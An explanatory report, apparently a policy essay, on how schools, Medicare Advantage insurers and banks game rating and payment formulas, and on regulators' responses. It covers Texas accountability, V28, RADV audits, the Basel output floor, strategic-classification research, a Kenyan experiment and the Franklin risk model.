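The same rating system can help some people and hurt others. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed 887,713 Texas pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999 until they were about 25. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed 25% of its tenth-graders to pass each state test in 1995, and the requirement rose by five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next without having changed. The researchers compared pupils from safe and at-risk years at the same school. They also studied pressure to reach "Recognized", the second-highest rating.

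They assigned each pupil to the first high school he or she attended, so a school couldn't improve its results by pushing weak pupils out. The table shows the effects on pupils who had failed a state test in eighth grade:

| | Pressure to avoid the lowest rating | Pressure to reach a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on the first try | +4.7 points | No significant change |
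| Newly in special education by tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Texas test scores overstated how much pupils were learning, but some of the weakest pupils still made lasting gains. Others were worse off because their school wanted a better rating.

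Deming and colleagues think schools took "the path of least resistance". Schools at risk of the lowest rating had about 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56% had passed mathematics in eighth grade. They couldn't exempt enough pupils to avoid that rating, so they had to teach, and their pupils completed more mathematics courses, including ones beyond the level of the test. Schools close to a high rating had about 114 pupils in a year group, and 84% had passed. A few pupils could decide the rating, so these schools put more of their weak pupils in special education, where their scores didn't count. Those pupils no longer had to pass the test to graduate, and they took less mathematics.

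When the researchers controlled for special-education status, the long-run harm disappeared. This suggests that the placements caused the harm, though pupils in special education may also differ in ways the data don't show. The researchers found almost no effect at schools where the low-scoring group was slightly too small to count toward the rating, which supports the idea that schools were responding to the formula.

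The estimates for the high rating are less certain, because its standard changed less from year to year. The study also compares pupils within one system, so it can't show whether Texas would have done better without ratings. The comparison would miss anything that every school did in response to the ratings, such as cutting time for art.

### Outcomes when AI raises the rating

The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies tests whether outcomes improved where an organization used AI to raise its rating. In the research on the four-hour target, the software was a screen that warned staff when a patient had waited too long. A program that predicts which patients will miss a screening, or which diagnoses are missing from a chart, could raise the score much more, and the older results can't show how much patients would benefit from that increase.

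An insurer could test whether its software improves outcomes by using it for a random half of its members. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yearly deaths from 4.7% to 4.6%, it would need about 700,000 people in each group. For a fall to 4.2%, it would need about 27,000. A smaller insurer could instead look at cancers that doctors found late, as long as it took the figures from a public cancer registry and not from records its own software had helped to complete.

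### Why some targets worked

Independent data help, but a target can improve outcomes without them. English hospitals timed their own patients, and the target still saved lives. Independent data also don't rule out gaming, because an organization that can't change its results may still be able to change which ones it has to report. In Texas, the state wrote the tests, but schools could influence whose results counted, and some used that influence to raise their ratings in ways that harmed their pupils.

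Whether outcomes improve with scores also depends on how directly the measure is linked to them. For a patient with sepsis, a shorter wait means earlier treatment, so a hospital that actually shortens the wait has already done some good. Readmissions can fall because care improved or because hospitals refused to provide it. Some Star Ratings measures, such as how quickly an insurer handles appeals, have little to do with how long most members live.

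The best evidence that outcomes depend on the easiest way to raise a score comes from Texas. Schools at both thresholds had the same tests and state rules, but only those near the high rating could reach it by exempting a few pupils. In England, the easiest response was a placeholder admission, which wasted money but still let the patient leave the emergency department sooner. These are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways.

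AI could change which way of raising scores takes the least work. A large Texas school probably couldn't have exempted half of its pupils, because staff would have had to assess each one and justify the decision. Mass exemptions would be easier if software drafted those assessments, but teaching would also be easier if software worked out why a pupil kept getting fractions wrong.

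## How regulators responded and what their changes achieved

Regulators can also influence which way of raising a score takes the least work. They can reduce the gain from a trick, stop counting the data it depends on, audit for it or rewrite the formula. The rated organizations then adjust, so a change that works at first may stop working within a few years. Medicare has the best-documented examples, but its figures measure how many diagnoses insurers recorded and don't separate the work of software from that of people.

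### Subtracting the expected inflation

The simplest remedy is to assume that every score is too high and reduce them all. CMS began cutting private plans' risk scores in 2010, and the cut reached 5.9% in 2018. The law sets that figure as a minimum, and CMS has not gone above it.

The cut lowers spending but leaves most of the reward for finding one more diagnosis. Without the cut, the insurer of KFF's imaginary Mr. Smith would receive $11,629 a year for his original record and another $2,092 for the added obesity code. The cut takes $686 from the first amount and only $123 from the second, so the added code still brings in $1,968.

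The 5.9% payment cut also penalizes insurers that record diagnoses no more fully than traditional Medicare does. They lose money to correct for score inflation they didn't cause, and would have to raise their scores by 6.3% to get it back. An insurer whose scores are 20% too high is still overpaid by about 13% after the cut (1.20 × 0.941 = 1.129). The cut therefore gives insurers that haven't inflated their scores a reason to start searching charts for more diagnoses.

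Insurers seem to have adapted to the cut. Correa and Patil report in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* that, even after the cut, coding raised payments by about 4% in 2018 and 2019 and by about 10% in 2022 and 2023. They attribute the growth to technology and better methods of finding diagnoses, but don't estimate how much each contributed. The figure is back to about 4% in 2026, but that now costs $22 billion a year, compared with $7 billion to $10 billion in 2018 and 2019.

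KFF describes one alternative, a larger cut for insurers that coded more intensively in the past. This would spare insurers that coded less, and it would make adding a diagnosis less profitable because doing so could lead to a larger cut later.

### Removing the diagnoses that insurers inflated most

Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a new payment model, V28. The old model counted roughly 9,800 diagnosis codes toward payment, and V28 counts about 7,800. CMS dropped or narrowed some of the conditions that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare, including vascular disease. It also gave several severity levels of the same illness equal payment weight. Diabetes, with or without complications, now adds 0.166 to a risk score, so an insurer gains nothing under V28 by replacing a code for uncomplicated diabetes with one for diabetes with complications.

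The new model seems to be the main reason MedPAC's estimates fell from 10% to 4%. Correa and Patil report that the decrease was greatest among the insurers that had coded most intensively.

These estimates are uncertain because MedPAC has to project the most recent years from older data. When it added the data for 2024, its estimate of the 2025 coding difference, before the 5.9% cut, dropped from 16.4% to 12.5%. That drop of almost four percentage points is about as large as the overpayment MedPAC now projects for 2026. The estimate fell partly because risk scores grew more slowly than MedPAC had expected.

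Insurers had warned that lower payments would mean fewer benefits for members. KFF cites an analysis of the first two years that found insurers cut benefits or raised members' costs by 17 to 24 cents for every dollar of the expected payment cut. Earlier research on payment changes had found a figure of about 50 cents. Insurers may have accepted lower profits this time. They may also have lost less money than expected, if they found new diagnoses to replace the ones that no longer counted.

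Vendors have already responded to V28 with training programs, coding manuals and specialized AI products, according to Correa and Patil. They expect coding to grow again because insurers still earn more by recording more diagnoses, and CMS continues to forecast rising risk scores.

### The dispute over what remains

Insurers prefer the lower estimate by CMS staff, but it covers an earlier year than MedPAC's:

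| | CMS staff | MedPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Payment year | 2022 | 2026 |
| Payment model applied | V28, which wasn't yet in use | V28, fully in use |
| Insurers' coding | As it was in 2022 | Projected from data up to 2024 |
| Overpayment after the 5.9% cut | 1.5% to 2% | About 4% |

In 2022, insurers were still choosing which diagnoses to look for under the old model. The staff estimate therefore shows how well V28 would have worked before anyone adapted to it.

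The overpayment would have to grow by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year to get from the staff's figure to MedPAC's. That is modest compared with the growth of about two points a year under the old model between 2019 and 2022, so the staff's figure is a poor guide to what Medicare is overpaying now. Even an overpayment of 1.5% would cost about $8 billion a year at 2026 payment levels.

At an insurers' lobbying event in September 2026, MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the commission's analysis of Medicare Advantage overpayments, according to Parduhn (2026) in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*.

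### Excluding chart reviews without a visit

From 2027, CMS will no longer pay for a diagnosis from an *unlinked* chart review, one that the insurer hasn't connected to a particular visit with a doctor or other provider. A 2019 report by the HHS inspector general estimated that these diagnoses led to $2.7 billion in potential overpayments in 2017. Patil and Graham note in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* that nearly 58% of private-plan contracts submitted unlinked reviews in 2022.

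CMS expects the exclusion to reduce payments by about 1.5%, or $7.1 billion, in 2027. After the proposal was announced in January 2026, Humana's shares fell 12% in after-hours trading and UnitedHealth's fell 9%, Healthcare Dive reported, though the same announcement included a disappointing increase in general payment rates.

KFF gives several reasons why the exclusion may save less than CMS expects. Unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, so most additions would still count. V28 had already ended payment for many of the conditions that insurers most often added this way, such as milder vascular disease. Insurers can also put more effort into linking reviews.

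Suppose an insurer's chart reviews add 300 diagnoses, 100 of which are not linked to a visit. The new rule would remove those 100, but if reviewers can link half of them to a visit, the insurer loses only 50, a sixth of the total. A language model can do much of this linking by searching visit notes for a mention of each condition. The link would show that the condition came up at an appointment, but not that anyone treated it.

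Congress could close this gap by excluding linked reviews too. The No UPCODE Act, which Senators Bill Cassidy and Jeff Merkley reintroduced in March 2025, would exclude diagnoses from all chart reviews and health risk assessments. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would save $124 billion over ten years. It would also end payments to insurers for real illnesses that a doctor treated but forgot to put on the claim. Payroll records gave regulators a better source of staffing figures than nursing homes' own forms, but the bill provides no comparable replacement for the diagnoses it would exclude.

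### Auditing a sample

CMS also checks diagnoses after it has paid for them. In a *risk adjustment data validation* (RADV) audit, it selects some of a contract's members and asks the insurer for medical records that support their diagnoses. If CMS recovered only the payments for errors in the sample, the amount would be small for a large insurer. The auditors can instead *extrapolate* by using the errors in the sample to estimate the overpayment for the whole contract.

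Suppose a contract has 100,000 members and auditors check 200 of them. They find 20 members with an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,000 each. The errors in the sample come to $60,000, or $300 per member checked, so the estimate for the whole contract is $30 million. To allow for an unlucky sample, the inspector general's auditors normally ask for the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. Here the standard deviation of the overpayments is $900, and the claim would be

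100,000 × ($300 − 1.645 × $900 / √200) = about $19.5 million.

With the same error rate in a sample of only 35, the claim would be about $5 million. A small sample therefore protects an insurer even when the auditors extrapolate.

A 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate audit findings for payments from 2018 onward. Insurers objected that traditional Medicare's records also contain unsupported diagnoses, and that CMS uses those records to set its prices. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a kidney disease code, but 10 of them don't have the disease, and each real case costs an extra $3,000. The average extra cost per code is then $2,700. An insurer with the same records receives $270,000 for its 100 codes, which equals the cost of its 90 real cases. If CMS takes back the payment for the 10 false codes after an audit, the insurer is left $27,000 short.

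The insurers calculate correctly, but they assume that false codes are the only errors in traditional Medicare. Missing codes have the opposite effect on prices. In the earlier kidney example, where doctors in traditional Medicare recorded only half of the real cases, a private insurer with perfectly accurate records was overpaid. A fair adjustment would have to account for both kinds of error.

The courts haven't settled this question. In September 2025, a federal judge in Texas threw out the 2023 rule in a case Humana had brought. CMS had originally used a statistical study to defend its refusal to adjust for errors in traditional Medicare, then switched to a legal argument in the final rule. The judge decided that insurers hadn't had a fair chance to comment on the new argument.

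In May 2025, CMS said it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible contracts every year, up from about 60, and check up to 200 records in each of the largest ones instead of 35. It planned to increase its staff of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000. Software would flag diagnoses that the records didn't seem to support, and the coders would verify them.

Coders who verify each flag protect insurers from false accusations, but they don't catch unsupported diagnoses that the software misses. To find those, they would also have to check a random sample of the diagnoses the software passed. CMS has also considered using AI in the payment formula. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Proposes Updating Medicare Drug Cost-Sharing, Plan Ratings* reports that the agency asked for ideas on how AI and new data sources could improve risk adjustment.

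On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed new audit rules as part of a broad plan against health-care fraud. CMS estimates that the audit changes could recover an average of $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). It had expected the 2023 rule to recover $4.7 billion over ten years. Auditing nine times as many contracts could explain much of the difference, but the $9 billion is a forecast, and CMS's last significant recovery from these audits was for payments made in 2007.

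CMS estimates that the whole plan would save $90 billion over a decade, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026). If the $9 billion forecast is right, audits would account for most of that. The plan would also require private insurers to tell CMS about suspected fraud, according to NCPA's *CMS issues proposed rule on program integrity for Medicare, MA, Medicaid, CHIP* (2026). NCPA represents independent pharmacies, which are among the businesses insurers would report. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

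Even a perfect audit would recover only part of the $22 billion that coding costs, because much of it may come from true diagnoses that nobody treated. Insurers and doctors can also respond to audits by improving the paperwork. Software that suggests a diagnosis can also draft the sentence that supports it, so auditors would find the evidence they require.

### Limiting what a low estimate can gain

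Bank supervisors can't easily tell whether a low default estimate is dishonest, so they have limited how much a bank can gain from one. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on an *output floor* in 2017. A bank calculates its *risk-weighted assets*, its loans and other assets multiplied by weights for how risky they are, once with its own models and once with standard weights that regulators set. The modeled total can't count as less than 72.5% of the standard one:

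minimum capital = 8% × the larger of (modeled total) and (0.725 × standard total).

The table shows the capital for a bank with a standard total of €100 billion. The middle column uses the level that applies in the European Union in 2026:

| Modeled total | Capital without a floor | Capital with a 55% floor | Capital with a 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 billion | €6.4 billion | €6.4 billion | €6.4 billion |
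| €60 billion | €4.8 billion | €4.8 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €50 billion | €4.0 billion | €4.4 billion | €5.8 billion |

Under the full floor, a bank that lowers its total from €80 billion to €60 billion saves €0.6 billion of capital instead of €1.6 billion, and lowering it further saves no more. But above the floor, a low estimate saves as much capital as before. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, cautious estimates for mortgages can also leave room for low estimates on company loans.

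A floor set by crude weights can discourage real caution as well as gaming. Once the floor applies, a bank that makes safer loans with the same standard weight doesn't need less capital, so it may prefer the riskier ones, which pay more interest.

Researchers can't yet say whether the floor has led banks to estimate risk more honestly, because few countries apply it in full. The EU started at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, though some temporary exceptions will last longer. The United Kingdom plans to start in January 2027. Canada had reached 67.5% when it postponed further increases indefinitely in 2025, partly because it was unclear when other countries would follow.

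### Changing the Star Ratings

Some revisions of a score close a single loophole, like the 2018 law on merged contracts or the use of insurance claims to check nursing homes' antipsychotic figures, while others change what the score rewards. In April 2026, CMS removed almost a dozen Star Ratings measures and returned to an older, more generous bonus system (Parduhn, 2026, *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul*). These changes will give insurers more than $18 billion extra over ten years.

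CMS wanted to drop measures of administrative work and measures on which insurers barely differed. This is reasonable, because a measure on which almost every insurer does well can't help people choose a plan. But removing measures gives each remaining one a larger share of the overall average. Suppose the removed measures had a combined weight of 20 out of 81. A star gained on blood pressure, which has a weight of 3, would then raise the average by 3/61, or 0.049, instead of 0.037. Insurers would have more reason both to treat high blood pressure and to repeat readings until they got a low one.

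CMS changed direction on November 20, when it proposed revisions to the Star Ratings that would reduce payments by more than $100 billion over a decade (Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*). That averages more than $10 billion a year, or over 60% of the $16 billion that MedPAC estimates the bonuses cost in 2026. The share would be smaller if bonus spending would otherwise have grown.

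The proposal covers the 2028 contract year. CMS says it wants more competition and more meaningful choices for members, according to NCPA's *CMS proposes changes to MA, Part D, MDPNP, and Star Ratings* (2026). In the earlier clinic example, a smaller reward would reduce both gaming and improvement, and the share of any gain that was real would stay the same. Because there is so little evidence that the bonus improved care, a cut of this size would probably save money without much harm to quality. Members might still lose some of the dental benefits and reduced charges that the bonus pays for.

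### England's one-word school grades

England changed how it publishes school ratings because of the harm they did to staff. Its school inspectorate, Ofsted, used to give each state school an overall grade of Outstanding, Good, Requires Improvement or Inadequate. After an Inadequate grade, a head teacher could lose her job and the school could be put under new management. In January 2023, the head teacher Ruth Perry took her own life after an inspection that would lower her school from Outstanding to Inadequate. A coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

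The government ended the overall grades in September 2024. Since November 2025, inspectors have used a report card to grade areas such as achievement, attendance and inclusion separately, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". They also make a separate yes-or-no judgment on whether a school keeps pupils safe.

Ofsted's report card now lets a parent see that a school teaches well but has poor attendance, which a single-word grade would have hidden. It also stops one weak area from deciding the whole verdict. But it has more cut points than the old system, and a newspaper can easily turn the separate grades back into a league table. An independent review that Ofsted commissioned, by Sinéad McBrearty of the charity Education Support, found that the new system didn't reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result.

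It is too early to know how the change will affect learning, but the old grades did some good. The economist Iftikhar Hussain compared primary schools that failed an inspection early in the school year with schools that failed after their pupils had taken that year's tests. Pupils at the schools that failed early scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher, and the gains persisted after they moved to secondary school, so short-term drilling is a less likely explanation. If report cards make failure less alarming, they could reduce these gains as well as the stress.

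### How lawsuits limit changes to a score

Before an American agency can change a formula to stop gaming, it generally has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its decision. Until the change is made, it must follow its existing rules. An insurer that loses money can ask a judge to check each of these steps. A single star in an insurer's quality rating can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a lawsuit is often a good investment even if the insurer will probably lose.

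One of these disputes was about how CMS calculated cut points. When CMS began removing extreme outliers for the 2024 ratings, it measured the five-point limit on yearly movement from what the previous year's cut points would have been without outliers. The insurer SCAN Health Plan argued that CMS had to measure it from the actual cut points, and in 2024 a federal judge agreed. CMS then recalculated ratings for the whole industry, raising those that had been too low and lowering none.

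Later that year, UnitedHealth won a case over a single test call to one of its call centers, which CMS had counted as a failure. Humana also challenged its 2025 ratings over a few test calls, but a judge rejected the challenge. Clover Health's lawsuit changed the national figures for 2026.

The number of lawsuits is growing. Centene sued CMS over its 2027 ratings in October 2026 (Parduhn, 2026, *Centene sues the CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings*), and by December Healthcare Dive was keeping a running list of such suits, *Tracking Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuits* (2026). Analysts expect insurers to challenge the November proposal too if CMS adopts it.

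Some of these lawsuits have corrected real mistakes, and insurers are entitled to rely on a published formula when they plan their spending. But insurers sue only over ratings they think are too low, and nobody has much reason to challenge one that is too high. These lawsuits can therefore raise the average score, like chart reviews that look only for missing diagnoses.

Legal risk also slows regulators down, and insurers can retrain the software that searches their charts much faster than regulators can change the rules. CMS first proposed its audit rule in 2018, adopted it in 2023, lost it in court in 2025 and proposed new audit rules in 2026. The inspector general questioned unlinked chart reviews in 2019, and CMS will stop paying for them in 2027, eight years later.

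## Designing a score that people will try to raise

Regulators have mostly changed their formulas after insurers or schools found the weak points. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to predict people's responses beforehand and choose a formula that accounts for them. Most of this work is mathematical, but one large experiment has tried the approach on real people.

### A game with two moves

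*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes scoring as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Contestant sees the rule and can then change her data, but she does so only if she gains more from being accepted than she loses by making the change. Jury wants to reach the decision that Contestant's original data would justify, so every change counts as gaming.

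Their example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants families that started with at least 100 books, each book costs $5, and every family would spend up to $250 to get a place, enough for 50 more books. With a cutoff of 100, the school admits every family that started with at least 50. With a cutoff of 150, it admits exactly the families that started with at least 100, as it intended.

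But the higher cutoff hurts honest families. A deserving family with 120 books now has to buy 30 useless ones or lose its place. The solution also works only if every family has the same budget. If some would spend $1,000 and others only $50, no single cutoff sorts them correctly.

Hardt and colleagues found fast methods for problems like the book example, where the cost of a change is the difference in cost between the old and new positions. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method is known. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. The approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

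If some of the new books get read, a cutoff of 150 is too strict. Shrivastava and colleagues show that, for a rule based on one feature, the best cutoff lies between the one that ignores people's responses and the one that treats them all as gaming. Its position depends on how much the responses improve the outcome, which the designer often doesn't know. Shavit and colleagues suggest finding out by applying different rules to different parts of the population and comparing the results. CMS could try this by region, though any insurer given the less generous formula would probably sue.

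### How much weight to give a measure that people can game

People differ in how well they can game a score, and Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what that does to the best formula. In a simple version of their model, θ is a person's true quality and γ is her gaming ability. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The designer sees only a signal x, such as a test result, and gives it a weight β:

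score = βx + constant, where x = θ + γβ.

The signal includes more gaming when the score depends on it more heavily. If the designer sets the constant so that scores are right on average, the expected squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real quality too little weight, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

A designer who ignores gaming estimates the weight from data collected before anyone had a reason to game. In those data x equals θ, so she chooses β = 1. Once people respond, her error is 1, which is no better than discarding the signal and giving everyone the average score.

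She can then refit the formula to the new data. The best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + β²), where β is the weight people were responding to, so her successive weights are 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73. They settle at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. This model is stable, like the bank's retrained default model, but it isn't the best one. A designer who works out in advance how people will respond and commits to a weight of about 0.59 has an error of 0.29.

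The table splits each error into the part that would remain even if the designer made the best possible use of the gamed data and the part that comes from not doing so.

| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Error left after the best use of the data | Error from not making the best use | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards the signal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
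| Refits until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data, so lowering it slightly loses almost no accuracy. The lower weight also gives people less reason to game the score, which makes the data more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss.

Committing to a weight is hard because the designer will later want to change it. After people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a statistician would recommend 0.74. Switching to it would cut this year's error to 0.26, because the gaming has already happened. The next year, people would expect the higher weight and game more. To keep the benefit of committing, the designer has to keep the weight lower than a statistician would recommend.

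A competitive lender can't easily do this, because a bank that underused credit data would be at a disadvantage. A regulator has no rivals and can write the weight into a rule. The slow procedures that let insurers get ahead of CMS also help a little, because they make it more believable that the agency would keep a promise not to refit the formula.

Most of the gain in this example comes from taking gaming into account, and commitment adds only a little. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can matter much more when the people with the lowest quality are the best at gaming. An online seller who pays for fake reviews, for instance, may also cut corners on the product. They assume that gaming produces nothing useful. If a school wants its pupils to study harder, it may do better by giving the test more weight.

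In the model, gaming does damage because people differ in how well they can game. If everyone gamed equally well, the designer could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no information. Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart, the economist behind Goodhart's law, have studied how to adjust machine-learning methods for manipulation. According to Frankel and Kartik, that work mostly covers cases where a correct adjustment recovers all the information. Medicare isn't such a case, because its insurers differ so much in how intensively they code.

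When a score uses several measures, the designer should reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to game. If the length of a person's credit history is harder to change than how much of her credit limit she is using, Frankel and Kartik would give the history relatively more weight in her credit score. Paying her card a few days early would then raise her score less.

### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

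To design a formula this way, someone has to find out how easily people can change each measure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, including the number of calls and texts but not their content. It imitated the lending apps through which 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan at the time. The law didn't allow the researchers to make loans, so they paid small weekly rewards instead.

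The researchers first observed people who had no reason to change their behavior. Then they paid randomly chosen people for single actions, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text. The number of texts was very easy to change. A reward of one US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while one cent for each person called during working hours increased the number of people called by an average of 0.5.

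In some weeks of the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a high income. In other weeks, they were rewarded for seeming intelligent or for being active on their phones. Half of the rules came from a standard statistical method, and the others were *robust* rules that allowed for the expected gaming. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.4 cents for each text a person sent, because people with higher incomes sent fewer. The robust rule deducted only 0.1 cents per text, but the two rules treated outgoing calls, which are harder to fake, almost the same.

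The researchers also decided at random whether participants saw the rule. Those who did could use sliders on the screen to calculate what different behavior would earn. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the square root of the average squared error) for all three kinds of reward together:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| On behavior from before the rewards | $3.70 | $3.75 |
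| In use, with the rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| In use, with the rule published | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The standard rule was slightly more accurate than the robust rule on the old data, but clearly less accurate once the rules were published. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while the published robust rule had an error only 8% higher than the secret standard rule. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports 9.3% instead of 8%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The groups were small, with 216 to 252 weekly observations in each of the four treatments.

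These rules were also inaccurate. Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income, and even the robust rule's typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well a rule withstands gaming, not about whether phone use can be used to identify who is poor. Participants also changed their behavior by hand, whereas an organization with software could probably find easier ways to change each measure.

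Few regulators could run such an experiment before issuing a formula, but a survey may give them part of the benefit. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* uses hypothetical questions to estimate how hard gaming would be. Its model predicts that an income rule built on those answers would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement from the full experiment, but that an intelligence rule would achieve no improvement. Neither survey-based rule went through a trial with participants.

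### Keeping the formula secret

Many companies keep their scoring rules secret and retrain them when they stop working. In Kenya, the standard rule clearly worked better when it was kept secret. Participants who knew only that the app rewarded people who seemed rich tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, the opposite of what would have earned them more, although these estimates are very noisy.

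The experiment was an easy test of secrecy, however, because participants never faced a secret rule after seeing the published rule for the same reward. Real borrowers can keep trying and tell each other what worked. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules over several months, then took $30,000 in one day.

Large organizations can learn a secret formula even more easily. An insurer with a million members could compare payments for people whose records differ by one diagnosis and see how much that diagnosis adds to the payment. A small insurer has fewer such pairs to compare, and a single borrower has none. Secrecy may therefore work best against the people with the least power to game the score.

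Retraining can also fail. In one simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how much harm gaming can do, the retrained rule kept switching between putting a heavy weight on the measure that was easiest to game and putting almost none on it. Each version fitted the latest data well but failed as soon as people responded to it.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. They accept that it may sometimes be necessary. Secrecy also does harm when people's response to a rule would improve the outcome. For example, drivers won't take a safety course to get an insurance discount they don't know about.

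Another option is to publish the formula but show the decision-maker only a single score instead of the full data. The economist Ian Ball studies an intermediary that chooses how to weight several features and passes on only the total. Frankel and Kartik explain that the intermediary can commit to its weights, while the decision-maker still does whatever seems best once it has the score. This partly solves the problem of the broken promise, because a lender that sees only the total can react to it more or less strongly but can't restore the weight on an easily gamed feature. The protection is weaker if the lender can also see the full credit report.

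### An AI model for setting Medicare payments

CMS may soon have to make these choices for a much more complicated formula. Its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Proposed Rule* (2025) explains that the agency asked for ideas on AI-based risk adjustment because the current system may encourage insurers to invest in coding and may put smaller and newer insurers at a disadvantage.

Daniel Shenfeld and eight co-authors published one candidate, called Franklin, in *Health Services Research* in March 2026. It uses the same diagnosis codes as the current formula but applies machine learning to find more complicated patterns in them. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health-policy institute where several of the developers are fellows, reports that they trained it on a 20% sample of traditional Medicare claims from 2018 and tested it on costs in 2019. Franklin explained 44%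 of the variation in costs between patients, compared with 15% for the current formula.

Franklin explains 44% of the variation in cost and the current formula explains 15%, so the developers describe Franklin as three times more accurate. The difference in dollar error is smaller. Franklin's typical error is √0.56, or 75%, of the error from predicting the average cost for everyone, compared with √0.85, or 92%, for the current formula. Franklin therefore reduces the typical error by about a fifth, which is still a large improvement for a model that needs no new data.

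Better predictions should make it harder for insurers to profit by attracting people who cost less than the formula expects. Penn LDI puts the simulated savings at $750 million to $3.25 billion a year. Even the higher figure is only about 15% of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding in 2026. The institute also acknowledges that if payments follow each patient's actual costs more closely, an insurer keeps less of what it saves by treating people efficiently.

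The bigger problem is that the test used claims from traditional Medicare, where doctors have little reason to add diagnoses. The designer in the weighting example also relied on data from before people responded to the score, and arrived at β = 1, a weight that fitted the old data perfectly and was useless once they responded. Franklin wouldn't necessarily do that badly, and the current formula has the same weakness. But Franklin's accuracy on these claims doesn't show how accurate it would be after private insurers had spent a year searching their records for the codes it rewards.

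Shenfeld says that even with Franklin, an arms race between CMS and insurers is "a real concern, especially in the age of AI", and that CMS also needs ways to detect upcoding and respond to it. An insurer could train its own copy of the model and use software to search for the combination of codes that would raise each member's payment most. The current formula is close to a price list, which a small insurer can read as easily as a large one. If finding the valuable codes took a team of data scientists, the new model could worsen small insurers' disadvantage, which CMS wants to reduce.

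CMS could adapt the Kenyan method by estimating how much more often insurers record each condition than patients' health explains, then paying less for the conditions with the largest excess. It already has some of the evidence for this, and V28 was a crude version of the same idea. CMS would need to do the same for new kinds of data. Prescriptions, for example, would become a less reliable check on risk scores if each one raised the payment.

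### When a score is too complex to contest

Anyone with a calculator can check what Medicare pays for KFF's hypothetical Mr. Smith, and adding up his coefficients reveals a mistake in KFF's list. A model like Franklin has no short list of numbers to add, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed for years.

Being able to check a formula matters most when the agency is wrong. Clover Health and SCAN both sued CMS and got their Star Ratings corrected. A judge can follow an argument about how to calculate a cut point, but if an insurer objected that a machine-learning model undervalued kidney disease in patients who also have diabetes, the judge would probably have to choose between two sets of experts.

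People also need to understand a score to improve it honestly. Shavit and colleagues give this as one reason for transparency, along with checking a model for fairness. A borrower can do little if she is told only that 900 features together made her risky, but she can act on advice to pay down a credit card.

The evidence that publishing a formula reduces its accuracy only slightly comes from simple rules. Björkegren and colleagues limited theirs to three features so that participants could understand them, and rounded the numbers because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals. Nobody has run a similar trial with a complex model. The researchers suggest that complex rules may lose some of their advantage once people start to game them. If so, a regulator that chose a simple formula would give up less accuracy than a test on old data implies.

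Outsiders can still check a complex model in some ways if they can run it. Franklin's developers found that it put Black and Hispanic patients in lower-cost groups more often than the current formula does. They attribute this to unequal access to care. Paying less for people who struggle to get treatment could make their access worse. To raise this objection, a patients' group would need a working copy of the model but wouldn't need to understand every step of the calculation. An insurer could use the same copy to find out which diagnoses to look for.

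## What the record implies for objectives given to AI systems

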